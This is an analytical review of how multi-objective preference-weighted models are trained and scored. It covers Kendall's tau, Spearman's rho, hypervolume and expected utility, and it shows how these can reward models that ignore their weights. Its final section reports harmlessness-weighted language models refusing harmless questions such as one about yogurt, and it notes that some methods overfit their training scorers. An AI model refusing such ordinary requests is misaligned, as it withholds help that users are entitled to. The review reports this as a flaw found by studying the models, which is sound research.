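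In a third task, the models rewrote 111 online comments, balancing how much of the original wording they kept against how well they hid clues about the writer. Across all eleven settings, the share of comments judged free of such clues varied by 0.018, or two comments, for Multi-Objective Control and by thirteen comments for LambdaMix without reward normalisation.

Karouzos and Aletras departed from the original setup by using a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, halving the tolerance φ and training a much smaller adapter (rank 8 instead of 64). Their result is still a reason not to assume that the penalty always produces a wide front.

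Tau, hypervolume and distance all depend on the scorers, and the published answers don't always match what the scores suggest. When asked which superpower it would not want, the model with all the weight on helpfulness listed some common superpowers and said goodbye, while the model with all the weight on harmlessness answered the question.

### Weights between the training weights

A user can type any weight, so a model that works only at the eleven training settings isn't much use. To test other weights, He and colleagues drew four groups of random whole numbers from 1 to 100, divided each number by 100, and used the results as weights on one objective.

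| Objectives | Method | Tau in the four groups | Hypervolume, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous, helpful | Multi-Objective Control | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 17.0, 19.7 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 16.3, 16.7 |
| Harmless, helpful | Multi-Objective Control | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 13.3, 15.6 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 | 9.3, 10.4 |

He and colleagues show the groups in a plot, but we can work out their size from the tau values alone. Swapping one pair changes tau by 2 divided by the number of pairs. The values here move in steps of 0.2, so each group has ten pairs and therefore five weights. A score of 0.8 means one pair is in the wrong order, and 0.6 means two are. Over all eight tests, Rewards-in-Context got six of 80 pairs wrong and Multi-Objective Control got none. The difference is real but small. A random ordering of five items has a 1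 in 120 chance of being perfect, so eight perfect scores show that the model was responding to its weights.

They can't easily show that the model learned anything about the weights between those it trained on. Training covered every multiple of 0.1, so no test weight was more than 0.05 from a training weight, and about one in ten test draws would match a training weight exactly. He and colleagues publish sample answers for five harmlessness weights they call "unseen" (0.03, 0.43, 0.60, 0.84 and 0.91), but the model had trained on 0.60.

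A model could memorise eleven ways of answering, one for each tenth from 0 to 1, and round every requested weight to the nearest tenth. It would treat those five weights as 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which are all different and in the right order, so it would score a perfect 1.0. Five random weights round to five different tenths about a third of the time. In the other groups, the rounding model would need luck to score 1.0, because at least two of its results would differ only by noise. Perfect scores in every group are therefore some evidence against pure rounding, but a group of five random weights is a weak test. Using the weights 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.49 would be a much stronger test, provided the averages covered enough questions to detect such small differences.

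The sample answers don't show whether the weight affected the output, because each weight is paired with a different question. At 97% helpfulness, the model listed fruits for someone with low potassium, while Rewards-in-Context's answer was to see a doctor. He et al. reasonably prefer the list. Testing the weight's effect would require asking the same question at several weights.

The hypervolumes in this test are larger than expected. For humour and helpfulness they range from 17.0 to 19.7, compared with 14.2 for the full sweep. They should be smaller, because a random group doesn't reach the ends of the front, and He and colleagues warn against comparing them with the main results for that reason. A more distant reference point may partly explain the difference, since they give (−3, −3) for this test and none for the main one. Multi-Objective Control's lead over Rewards-in-Context on humour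 and helpfulness shrinks from 112% in the full sweep to between 2% and 21% here.

### Leaving out part of the range

He et al. acknowledge that they test only interpolation. They argue that extrapolation doesn't apply to their setup because the training weights include (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every valid setting lies between those two. This is true only because they chose to train on those endpoints. One could instead leave the endpoints, or a block of weights in the middle, out of training.

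One harder test would train a model on weights from 0 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 1, then test it at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Another would train only on weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and test the extremes. Tau would be a poor measure for either test, because a model that rounds each unseen weight to the nearest trained one would tie some pairs of results and order all the others correctly. By the formula above, it would still score 0.93 over the full sweep with the middle missing from training and 0.78 with the ends missing. A better method would be to train a second model on the whole range and measure how far apart the two models' rewards are at the missing weights.

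In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on simulated robots that trade off goals such as speed and energy use. The agents learned from stored runs, each labelled with its weights. The researchers deleted runs from inside the weight range in one version of the data and from both ends in another, then evaluated each agent at 501 evenly spaced weights. For the missing regions, they added a measure called *return deviation*, the average squared distance between the rewards an agent obtained and the best rewards that a separate network predicted for those weights. Lower values are better. The table shows results for one two-legged robot. MODT and MORvS are earlier methods, and MODULI is Yuan and colleagues' own.

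| Walker2d | Hypervolume, full data | Hypervolume, gaps inside | Hypervolume, ends missing | Deviation, gaps inside | Deviation, ends missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODT | 4.89 | 5.01 | 4.75 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| MORvS | 5.14 | 5.14 | 4.85 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| MODULI | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Hypervolume didn't fall for any of the three methods when the data had gaps inside the range, presumably because results on either side of a gap dominate most of the area in it. Return deviation did differ between the methods with these gaps. For both MORvS and MODULI, it was higher with the ends missing than with gaps inside on all six robot tasks. On Hopper, MODULI's return deviation rose from 0.22 to 2.42. Some of that increase could come from the predicting network, which has to extrapolate what is attainable at the ends.

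At the missing weights, a simple imitation method earned very low rewards that didn't match the request. Before its designers added a component for unfamiliar weights, MODULI tended to produce the behaviour for the nearest training weights. This is the rounding model in practice, and a test with only small gaps between training weights would hardly reveal it. The added component learns how behaviour changes with the weights and continues the trend. With it, MODULI filled part of the gaps and extended the front slightly at both ends.

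No test on language models has been as direct, but a few results are relevant. When Lee and colleagues drew their training weights mostly from the middle of the range, their sweep came close to testing extreme weights left out of training. The Pareto front held up for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed for humour and helpfulness, so whether a language model can extrapolate to extreme weights seems to depend on the objectives.

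*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mixtures of helpfulness and verbosity at increasing distances from the usual training range. It expresses a mixture as an angle, with 0° for helpfulness alone and 45° for equal weight on both. The paper compares requesting the target mixture five times with requesting five nearby mixtures once each, in both cases keeping the answer that scores best on the target. This measures only indirectly how well a model follows the requested mixture. If the model does poorly when asked for the target, requesting nearby mixtures should give the better answer more often.

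For a model trained to accept such mixtures, the detour's win rate on one dataset rose from 55% of comparisons at 10° to 69% at 45°. Mao and colleagues also tested an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which serves as a control although they didn't treat it as one. That model was never trained on numerical mixtures, so no weights are outside its training range. Yet the detour's win rate rose even more steeply with it on another dataset, from 52% to 94%. Something other than distance from the training weights must be involved there. Five different requests may give more varied answers to choose from.

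Methods that merge models can also leave the usual range by using mixing coefficients below 0 or above 1, as Bone Soup does. This extrapolates from the trained models, even if the user's weights are ordinary. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such coefficients for helpfulness and verbosity and reports that its method gave broader coverage and smoother trade-offs than its baselines.

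### Three objectives

With three objectives, the results can no longer be described by a single angle, so He and colleagues calculated tau separately for each objective, between its weight and its reward. They used eleven settings: all the weight on one objective (three settings), half each on two (three), equal thirds (one), 0.6 on one and 0.2 on each of the others (three), and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

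| Objective | Multi-Objective Control | p-value | Rewards-in-Context | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.828 | 0.0006 | 0.229 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness | 0.506 | 0.038 | 0.343 | 0.15 |
| Humour | 0.648 | 0.007 | 0.428 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.661 | | 0.333 | |

The hypervolumes were 50.3 and 27.6. Both methods used the same eleven settings, so the p-values are comparable this time, and they favour Multi-Objective Control. This is the clearest difference in tau between two methods in the paper.

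It is also the only test in which Multi-Objective Control falls well short of a perfect score. A little of the shortfall is unavoidable, because tau gives no credit for ordering settings with equal weights, such as the three that give harmlessness a weight of zero. With the usual adjustment for ties, the highest possible tau is about 0.95 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 0.93 for humour. Of the 50 or so pairs with different weights, Multi-Objective Control put roughly 3 in the wrong order for harmlessness, 12 for helpfulness and 7 for humour. For Rewards-in-Context, the figures are about 19, 16 and 13.

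Even an exact maximiser can reverse some pairs when there are three objectives, so part of the remaining shortfall could in principle occur even if the model followed the weights exactly. But if the front were part of a sphere around the origin, a maximiser's rewards would be proportional to the weights, scaled to a fixed length, and at these eleven settings they would be in perfect order on all three objectives. This explanation is also harder to apply to He and colleagues' method, because their penalty aims at rewards that match the weights, and such rewards are always in order. By that standard, helpfulness in particular was only loosely under control.

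In a six-objective game where the agent moves down a tree to collect fruit with different nutrients, Multi-Objective Control achieved nearly three times the hypervolume of weighted-sum training. The paper reports no tau for this game, so the result doesn't show whether the agent followed its weights.

### Training on something close to the test

He and colleagues tested what the penalty contributes by training Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness and helpfulness with the full training objective and with each part removed in turn. The last column is calculated from tau and the 55 pairs of settings in an eleven-setting sweep.

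| Training goal | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.91 | 0.964 | 1 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.564 | 12 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.018 | 27 |

Control became much worse without the penalty, as He and colleagues expected. Hypervolume also fell by 42%, which is strange because the remaining goal rewards high scores. Perhaps the model gave similar answers at many settings and so covered only a small part of the front, the same failure that Lee and colleagues saw with MO-ODPO. A weighted sum doesn't have to cause this, since MAESTRO trains on one without such a penalty and gets wide fronts. He and colleagues report one figure for each version and no repeated runs, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

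Training on the penalty does not guarantee a high tau, even though the penalty pulls rewards towards the weights and tau checks whether rewards follow them. The best evidence is the last row of the table, where a model trained only on the penalty ordered its results no better than chance. The penalty's targets all lie at or below the average reward, so the easiest way to satisfy it may be to write worse answers at every setting, which is consistent with the low hypervolume. When there are only two objectives, tau also does not favour matching proportions over maximising as a reading of the weights. Both require that rewards never move in the wrong direction, and MORLHF, which only maximises, gets a perfect score.

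Like Rewards-in-Context, Multi-Objective Control took its rewards from the same networks in training and testing, which is a more serious overlap. The baselines used these networks too, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't show whether a human reader would agree with the order.

He and colleagues also left out the two measurements that would test their central claim most directly. They train the model to reduce a distance they define between normalised rewards and weights, but they don't report that distance for any of the language models, so the match with proportions that they plotted for the fisherman remains untested on text. They also don't report the weighted sum achieved at each setting. MORLHF, which was trained separately for each of its five settings, would have had its best chance of winning on that measure.

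## Game-playing agents: scores that cannot detect a model ignoring its weights

Every language model compared so far received its preference weights in some form, so those comparisons can't show how a model would score without them. In 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this on game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, one that received the weights and two that did not. The agents are small networks that train in minutes, so they are very different from language models. But some of the same scores are used for language models, and a formula that gives a high score to an agent that doesn't respond to the weights can do the same for a language model.

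### Three agents and three games

The agent that receives the weights is MOPPO, a multi-objective version of PPO. It takes the weights as input along with the game state, predicts the future reward on each objective separately, and uses the weights to combine the objectives in each training update. The second agent trains the same way but does not receive the weights as input, so it can only learn one way of playing that does reasonably well on average across the different weights. The third is ordinary PPO, which maximises a single reward.

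The games are Tetris, a version of Snake in which many snakes share a grid, and a simplified MOBA, a team battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each game has three objectives, such as avoiding collisions in Snake or clearing several lines at once in Tetris.

For each game, the researchers trained 30 agents of each type from different random seeds. They kept the best according to game performance and the equally weighted return, which is the total reward with later rewards discounted. They then ran 30 batches of episodes, changing MOPPO's weights between batches to cover 30 evenly spaced settings. Because they selected agents this way, the published results don't show how much controllability varies between training runs. The selection also favoured agents that play well over agents that respond well to their weights.

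### Expected utility

Besides hypervolume and sparsity, the study reports two scores that take the weights into account. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed the first, *expected utility*:

EU = average over w of max (w·v), where v ranges over all the reward vectors in the sweep

For each weight setting, the formula takes the highest weighted sum of any reward vector in the whole sweep, even if a different setting produced that vector. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the formula for a set of policies (ways of acting) and a user who gets the best one for their needs. That makes sense if the user can pick from the set. If an agent takes the weights as an input, the user gets whatever policy the agent follows for those weights, which may not be the best one in the set.

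Suppose an agent swaps its two weights. At weights (0.8, 0.2) it returns the reward vector (1, 4), and at (0.2, 0.8) it returns (4, 1). Its expected utility is 3.4, the same as if it had returned each vector at the right setting, but the weighted sum it achieves is 1.6 at both settings.

Other papers use the same name for a different formula. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both average the weighted sum the agent achieves at each setting it is given. This is the inner product score from the Bone Soup experiments, and it gives the backwards agent 1.6. The 2024 paper notes that this version also counts poor results that hypervolume and sparsity ignore because other results dominate them. Expected utilities from two papers are comparable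 only if both used the same formula.

### Cosine similarity

The second score, *cosine similarity*, measures how closely the reward vector points in the same direction as the weights:

cos(w, v) = (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

The score equals 1 when the rewards are in the same ratio as the weights, so it tests whether the model follows the weights as proportions. With weights of 0.7 for wood and 0.3 for fish, the maximising fisherman returns 100 pieces of wood and no fish. He scores 0.92 rather than 1, even though his weighted sum is the highest possible.

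*PD-MORL* (2022) used cosine similarity during training to guide an agent towards rewards that match its weights. Its designers found that weights and attainable rewards don't naturally match, so they fitted a function to translate one into the other. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used cosine similarity to measure controllability. Yang, Zhou and colleagues reported significantly better controllability than earlier methods in tasks with up to six objectives.

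Cosine similarity measures the size of an error but not its direction. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), the reward vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 0.89, although one has more reward on the first objective and the other has more on the second. A reader can't tell from the score which weight needs correcting.

An agent that ignores its weights can also score high. When all rewards are positive, the cosine can't fall below 0. At (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the backwards agent scores 0.47, and an agent that always returns (3, 3) scores 0.86. With three objectives, an agent that always returns three equal rewards averages about 0.84 over all possible weights, or about 0.78 over a regular grid of 28 settings that includes the extremes. Readers should compare any published cosine similarity with a baseline like this.

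### The standard scores

The table gives the scores for all three agents. Hypervolume, sparsity and cosine similarity use rewards rescaled to a 0–1 range within each game, while expected utility uses the original rewards.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (×10⁻³) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | PPO | 1.330 | 0.4 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
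| | MOPPO | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 0.5 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.310 | 0.4 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.118 | 0.0 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO | 0.428 | 23.4 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

In the battle game, PPO has more than three times the hypervolume of MOPPO, the only agent a user can control, and higher expected utility. In Snake, PPO again leads on both scores, and the two agents tie on cosine similarity. MOPPO comes first on all three scores only in Tetris. Sparsity separates MOPPO from the other agents in every game, but it ranks MOPPO worst, since lower values are supposed to be better and MOPPO has the highest.

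In the battle game, the researchers measured hypervolume from a point 0.1 below the worst result on each objective, so the largest possible value was 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO reached 1.330, which means it must have come very close to the best observed return on all three objectives at once. Whatever weights a user chose, PPO would have achieved about the highest weighted sum of the three agents, without ever seeing the weights. Choosing by hypervolume would therefore give the right agent to someone who wants to maximise the weighted sum, but it wouldn't reveal that the weights have no effect.

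The standard scores did rank the controllable agent higher when the two agents were trained in the same way and differed only in whether they received the weights. MOPPO beats MOPPO without weights on hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity in all three games, though in the battle game the first two leads are only 6% and 3%. The scores were misleading when the unresponsive agent was a better player. Most published comparisons are open to this error because they compare methods with different training recipes.

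The expected utility formula counts choices the agent doesn't make, but this flaw doesn't explain PPO's lead either. An agent that gives the same result at every setting gains nothing from being allowed to choose the best one, so PPO would score almost the same under a corrected formula based on the agent's actual choices. MOPPO's score could not rise, so PPO would stay ahead in the battle game and Snake.

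### Rank correlation for each objective

As a remedy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a rank correlation between each weight and the return on its objective. They use *Spearman's rho*, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on ranks. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of settings and d is the difference between a setting's rank by weight and its rank by reward. If five settings are in the right order except that the last two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Kendall's tau would be 0.8, because it ignores how far out of place each item is.

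Rho takes account of how many places an item has moved, but it uses only ranks, which contain no information about the size of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get the same rho as rewards of 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 100. The researchers recommend rho over tau when returns should be roughly proportional to weights, but that isn't a good reason to choose it, because rho can't measure proportionality.

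These are the results for MOPPO. An asterisk marks a reported p-value below 0.001.

| Game | Objective | Reward per event | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | Avoid dying | −1 | 0.520* |
| | Gain experience | 0.00169 | 0.737* |
| | Destroy towers | 4.53 | 0.056 |
| Snake | Eat food | 0.1 | −0.160 |
| | Eat other snakes' remains | 0.01 | −0.655* |
| | Avoid collisions | −1 | 0.959* |
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | 0 to 1 | 0.874* |
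| | Drop pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.733* |
| | Rotate pieces | 0.01 | 0.695* |

In Snake, the collision weight works very well, but the weight on remains eaten has the opposite of its intended effect. The average rho of 0.05 hides both results and would suggest an agent that almost entirely ignores its weights. The researchers criticise earlier papers for reporting only averages, but their own definition of controllability includes a total over objectives, which has the same problem.

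MOPPO did best in Tetris, the only game for which its training settings were tuned. In the other two games it used the software's default settings. The lack of tuning may explain some of the weak control in those games, so the differences between games provide little evidence about which kinds of objectives are hard to control.

One asterisk also looks wrong, because a rho of 0.520 across 30 settings has a p-value of about 0.003. Either that test used more data points or the asterisk is an error, though the response is probably real in both cases.

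The researchers also changed the weights in the middle of a Tetris game. For the first 500 steps, the weights were split equally between dropping pieces and clearing lines, with none on rotation. For the next 500, all the weight was on rotation. After a short lag, the agent rotated pieces much more often. This shows directly that the weights affect behaviour, but the test used a single game and the largest possible change in the rotation weight, so it doesn't show whether the agent would respond to a smaller change, such as from 0.4 to 0.5.

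### Does rho catch a model that ignores its weights?

The researchers propose rho because other scores can't detect when a model ignores its weights, but they never calculate it for the two agents that do this. Rho is undefined if either list of values is constant, because the formula then divides by zero. The researchers leave it out when the variation is close to zero, and they consider it uninformative for agents that don't use the weights.

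Rho could probably have been calculated for an unresponsive agent, because such an agent's returns still vary a little from batch to batch. With 30 settings, that rho would fall between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases. MOPPO's results for towers (0.056) and food (−0.160) are well inside that range, so on those two objectives rho provides no evidence that the only controllable agent responds to its weights at all.

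A tester can create a similar control for a language model without training anything. The tester runs the model repeatedly at one fixed setting, with fresh samples each time, and scores the results as if they came from a sweep. This would give a baseline for every measure: the value the same model gets when its preference weights never change.

An agent that responds only slightly to its weights is harder to detect. The timid fisherman scores a perfect 1 on both rho and the controllability score from Bone Soup, while the maximising fisherman scores lower (0.89 at weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9).

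Using rho also assumes that each reward should rise with its own weight. With three objectives whose weights vary together, as in all three games, even an exact maximiser can break this rule. The negative result for eating other snakes' remains in Snake therefore does not prove a fault. A collision subtracts 1 point and a bite of remains adds 0.01, so avoiding slightly more collisions can make up for many missed bites.

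Checking the setting that puts all the weight on eating remains would settle this, because an exact maximiser would eat at least as much there as at any other setting. The researchers suspect a problem in the reward design and describe the relationship between this weight and eating as inverted, so MOPPO probably fails this test. One possible cause is that raising this weight usually lowers the weight on collisions, and a snake that crashes early has less time to eat.

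### An ordering score that gives full marks for no response

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, had already proposed a score based on Spearman's rho. Their benchmark simulates city management. An agent divides resources such as water and labour among competing demands, with weights that say how much each objective matters. The *ordering score* sweeps each weight from 0 to 1, calculates rho for the matching reward, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

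score = (ρ + 1) / 2

It then averages over all objectives and repeated sweeps. A random order scores 0.5 on this scale, which makes weak results look better than they are. On one five-objective problem, *PD-MORL* scored about 0.57, equivalent to a rho of only 0.13.

The bigger problem is that the algorithm assigns a score of 1 when rho is undefined, which happens when a reward is the same at every step of a sweep. The benchmark runs agents without randomness, so an agent that ignored its weights would end with the same allocation every time and get a perfect score on every objective. Leaving such cases out, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues do, at least lets readers see that something is missing. A score of 0.5 would also be reasonable, since the agent did no better than chance.

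Jiang and colleagues intended the ordering score to accompany hypervolume, and their results show why one can't replace the other. On a problem with 100 demands, a graph neural network (a network designed for data about connections) reached a hypervolume of 12.9 million, compared with 3.3 million for a standard network. But its ordering score was lower, at 0.68 against 0.88. One possible explanation is that the standard network found poorer solutions but followed the weights more consistently. Another is that it neglected some objectives entirely and got full marks for them under the rule for constant rewards. Reporting how many sweeps had constant rewards would show which explanation is right.

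### Adding the size of the response

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores the size of changes in reward. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added measures of size in *One Policy, Many Styles*, a study of simulated humanoid robots. The robots walked towards a target while following weights on five aspects of style, such as energy use, arm swing and smoothness. The researchers raised each aspect's weight in turn from 0.05 to 0.95 and shrank the other four in proportion. This kind of sweep avoids the three-objective problem.

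Their main measure, Self-PRR, is the average slope of a reward against its own weight. Their *rank accuracy* is the share of pairs of settings that are in the right order. They compared several ways of training the robot that differ in when they combine the objectives. The table shows results for two of these methods, averaged over three training runs.

| When training combines the objectives | Slope (Self-PRR) | Rank accuracy | Average effect on other objectives |
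|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, as one reward | 0.454 | 0.847 | 0.285 |
| Later, after judging actions on each objective | 0.232 | 0.811 | 0.108 |

The first robot responded about twice as strongly as the second, but their rank accuracies differed by only 0.036. Rank accuracy alone would make the two seem about equally controllable.

The slope also fails to show where along the weight range a reward changes. When the weights are evenly spaced, the intermediate results cancel out of the average, leaving only the difference between the last reward and the first, divided by the range of the weight. A robot whose reward changes only below a weight of 0.4 therefore gets the same slope as one whose reward changes steadily between the same two endpoints. Huang and colleagues found that the energy reward levelled off at a weight of about 0.4 under every training method they tried. Rank accuracy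 detects part of this problem, because a flat stretch puts some pairs in random order, but a plot of each reward against its weight shows it immediately.

The last column is harder to interpret because a model can affect other objectives by following the weights correctly. The weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the rest, and the other rewards ought to fall if the objectives conflict. The proportional fisherman, for example, follows the weights exactly and gives up one fish for every extra piece of wood, so his effect on the other objective is as large as his intended response. Huang and colleagues treat effects on other objectives as leakage and prefer training methods that keep them small.

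## MAESTRO: the worst-served setting and reward models not used in training

A good average over a sweep can hide a few settings that a model handles badly. Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO, the model from the hunting example, to find such settings and train on them. They also scored every method's answers a second time, using reward models not used in training. One baseline did worse under the second scoring, which also exposed a fault in a harmlessness scorer that several other studies rely on.

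### Choosing the weights to train on

MAESTRO takes its weights from a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". After the prefix come a one-line description of each objective and an instruction to favour the higher-weighted one when they conflict. Without the descriptions, the Pareto front did not extend as far at its extremes.

Training on weights from a fixed distribution maximises an average, and an average can rise while some settings get worse. If a change raises the weighted sum by 1 at 90% of settings and lowers it by 1 at the rest, the average still goes up by 0.8. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. Like MO-ODPO, it uses a Dirichlet distribution, but with a separate parameter for each objective. The ratio between the parameters sets the average weights, and their total sets how tightly the draws gather around that average. Both parameters start at 1,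 which makes all weightings equally likely. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw 8 questions, and a weight setting for each from the current distribution.
2. Have the model answer them, and score each answer on every objective.
3. Replace each reward with a number between 0 and 1, a smoothed version of the share of the other seven answers that it beats. Take the weighted sum of these numbers.
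4. Shift the distribution's parameters so that settings with low sums become more likely.
5. Draw 64 questions with weights from the new distribution, and train the model on its answers with PPO, using the ordinary weighted reward.

Step 4 multiplies each parameter by exp(−0.1g), where g estimates how fast the average sum would rise if that parameter increased. If the low sums occur near equal weights, both parameters grow and later draws move towards the middle. Step 3 keeps an objective with larger numbers from dominating the choice of weights. When Lee and colleagues replaced step 3 with simple rescaling, the fronts changed little.

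Training took one pass through the data and 8.95 GPU hours. Rewarded Soups took 18.5 hours, and the eleven separate MORLHF runs took 102.

### The lowest weighted sum and the gap

Lee and colleagues add two measures to hypervolume and the inner product score. If s(w) = w·r(w) is the weighted sum that a model achieves at setting w, then over the sweep

lowest weighted sum = min s(w)

gap = max s(w) − min s(w)

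If the lowest weighted sum is high and the gap is small, the model should serve every user reasonably well. But Lee and colleagues warn that a model that ignores the preference weights can also have a small gap, so they advise reading the gap together with the lowest weighted sum and the front.

The fishing task shows how much it matters to look at the front. The table uses the same five weights as before and adds an agent that always returns 50 wood and 50 fish.

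| Agent | Average weighted sum | Lowest weighted sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 74.0 | 50 | 40.0 |
| Proportional | 66.0 | 50 | 32.0 |
| Timid | 51.6 | 50 | 3.2 |
| Ignores its weights | 50.0 | 50 | 0.0 |

All four agents have the same lowest weighted sum, and the gap ranks them in exactly the wrong order for anyone who wants a high weighted sum. The same problem arises outside the fishing example. On any front without dents, some fixed result has practically the same lowest weighted sum as a perfect maximiser, so these two measures can't show that a model responds to its weights.

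The gap arises because a model can concentrate on one objective at the ends of the sweep but has to compromise in the middle. The "worst-served" setting therefore has the lowest weighted sum, but the model may fall further short of what it could achieve at another setting. Measuring this shortfall would require an estimate of the best attainable sum at each setting, which separately trained MORLHF models could provide. Lee and colleagues note that this comparison is possible but only plot the two fronts.

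The setting with the lowest weighted sum also depends on the arbitrary zero of each reward scale. Suppose a model's answers score (2, 0) at weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1) at weights (0.1, 0.9). The weighted sums are 1.8 and 0.9, so the second setting is the worst served. Adding 2 to every score on the second objective changes the sums to 2.0 and 2.7, so the first setting is now the worst served, even though the answers are the same. Step 3 avoids this problem during training because adding a constant doesn't change which answers beat which.

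### Results over five training runs

The table gives averages over five random seeds. Panacea is a single model that receives its weights through its adapter instead of its prompt.

| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Lowest weighted sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails: harmless, helpful | MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| | Bone Soup | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
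| | Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| | Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |
| BeaverTails: humorous, helpful | MAESTRO | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| | Bone Soup | 6.98 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 5.54 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| | Panacea | 4.46 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 4.55 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 2.31 |
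| Summaries: quality, faithfulness | MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |
| | Bone Soup | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.26 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
| | Panacea | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 | 3.14 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.32 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO came first on every measure. Most of its leads were much larger than the variation between runs, but Panacea was close behind on harmlessness and helpfulness.

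Adding the gap to the lowest weighted sum gives the highest weighted sum, the one at the best-served setting. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the highest sum is 1.92 for MAESTRO, 2.19 for Rewards-in-Context, 2.33 for Rewarded Soups and 2.41 for Bone Soup. Part of MAESTRO's small gap therefore comes from a lower maximum. Its training seems to have reduced reward at the best-served settings in exchange for higher reward at the worst-served ones.

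A model that ignored its weights could score almost the same as MAESTRO on three of the four measures. If it always returned 1.92 on one objective and 0.76 on the other, it would match MAESTRO's lowest weighted sum and gap, and its inner product score would be 1.34, slightly above MAESTRO's 1.32. The evidence that MAESTRO responds to its weights comes from the plots, where its results spread along a wide front.

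On summaries, MAESTRO led in hypervolume by only 0.008, far less than its standard deviation of 0.11. It came third on the inner product score and the gap, and fourth on the lowest weighted sum, the quantity closest to its training goal. Lee and colleagues say this is because the objectives hardly conflict, which leaves few hard settings for the method to find. The gaps are still large, probably because the two scorers use different ranges. As weight moves from the lower-scoring objective to the higher-scoring one, the weighted sum rises even if the summaries stay the same.

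Bone Soup may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Lee and colleagues left out the step that moves the merged model further from its starting point, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. They also set β to 0.7 rather than the 0.6 that Xie and colleagues recommend, because the front collapsed at 0.6. However, MAESTRO traced a better front than Bone Soup at all three learning rates they tried.

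### Scoring the same answers again

To check whether the methods had learned the quirks of the reward models used in training, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with a held-out reward model for each objective. The answers were the same, so any change in the results came from the reward models.

MAESTRO's front remained the outermost on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, while the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context had learned to reproduce the scores of its particular reward models, since those scores appear in its prompts. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning also trains a model to score well on particular reward models, so it doesn't fully explain why only Rewards-in-Context fell so far behind. Rewards-in-Context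 also already had the lowest hypervolume for this pair on BeaverTails under the original scorers. The new results appear only as plots, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new scorers from this earlier gap.

The second scoring also showed a problem that affected every method. HH-RLHF includes ordinary questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused to answer questions like this. The training scorer gave the refusals positive scores for harmlessness, but the held-out scorer gave them negative ones. Under the held-out scorers, in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front, putting more weight on harmlessness made the answers both less helpful and less harmless.

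The held-out scorer is also a network and makes errors too, but it is clearly right on the yogurt question, because refusing to discuss yogurt doesn't protect anyone.

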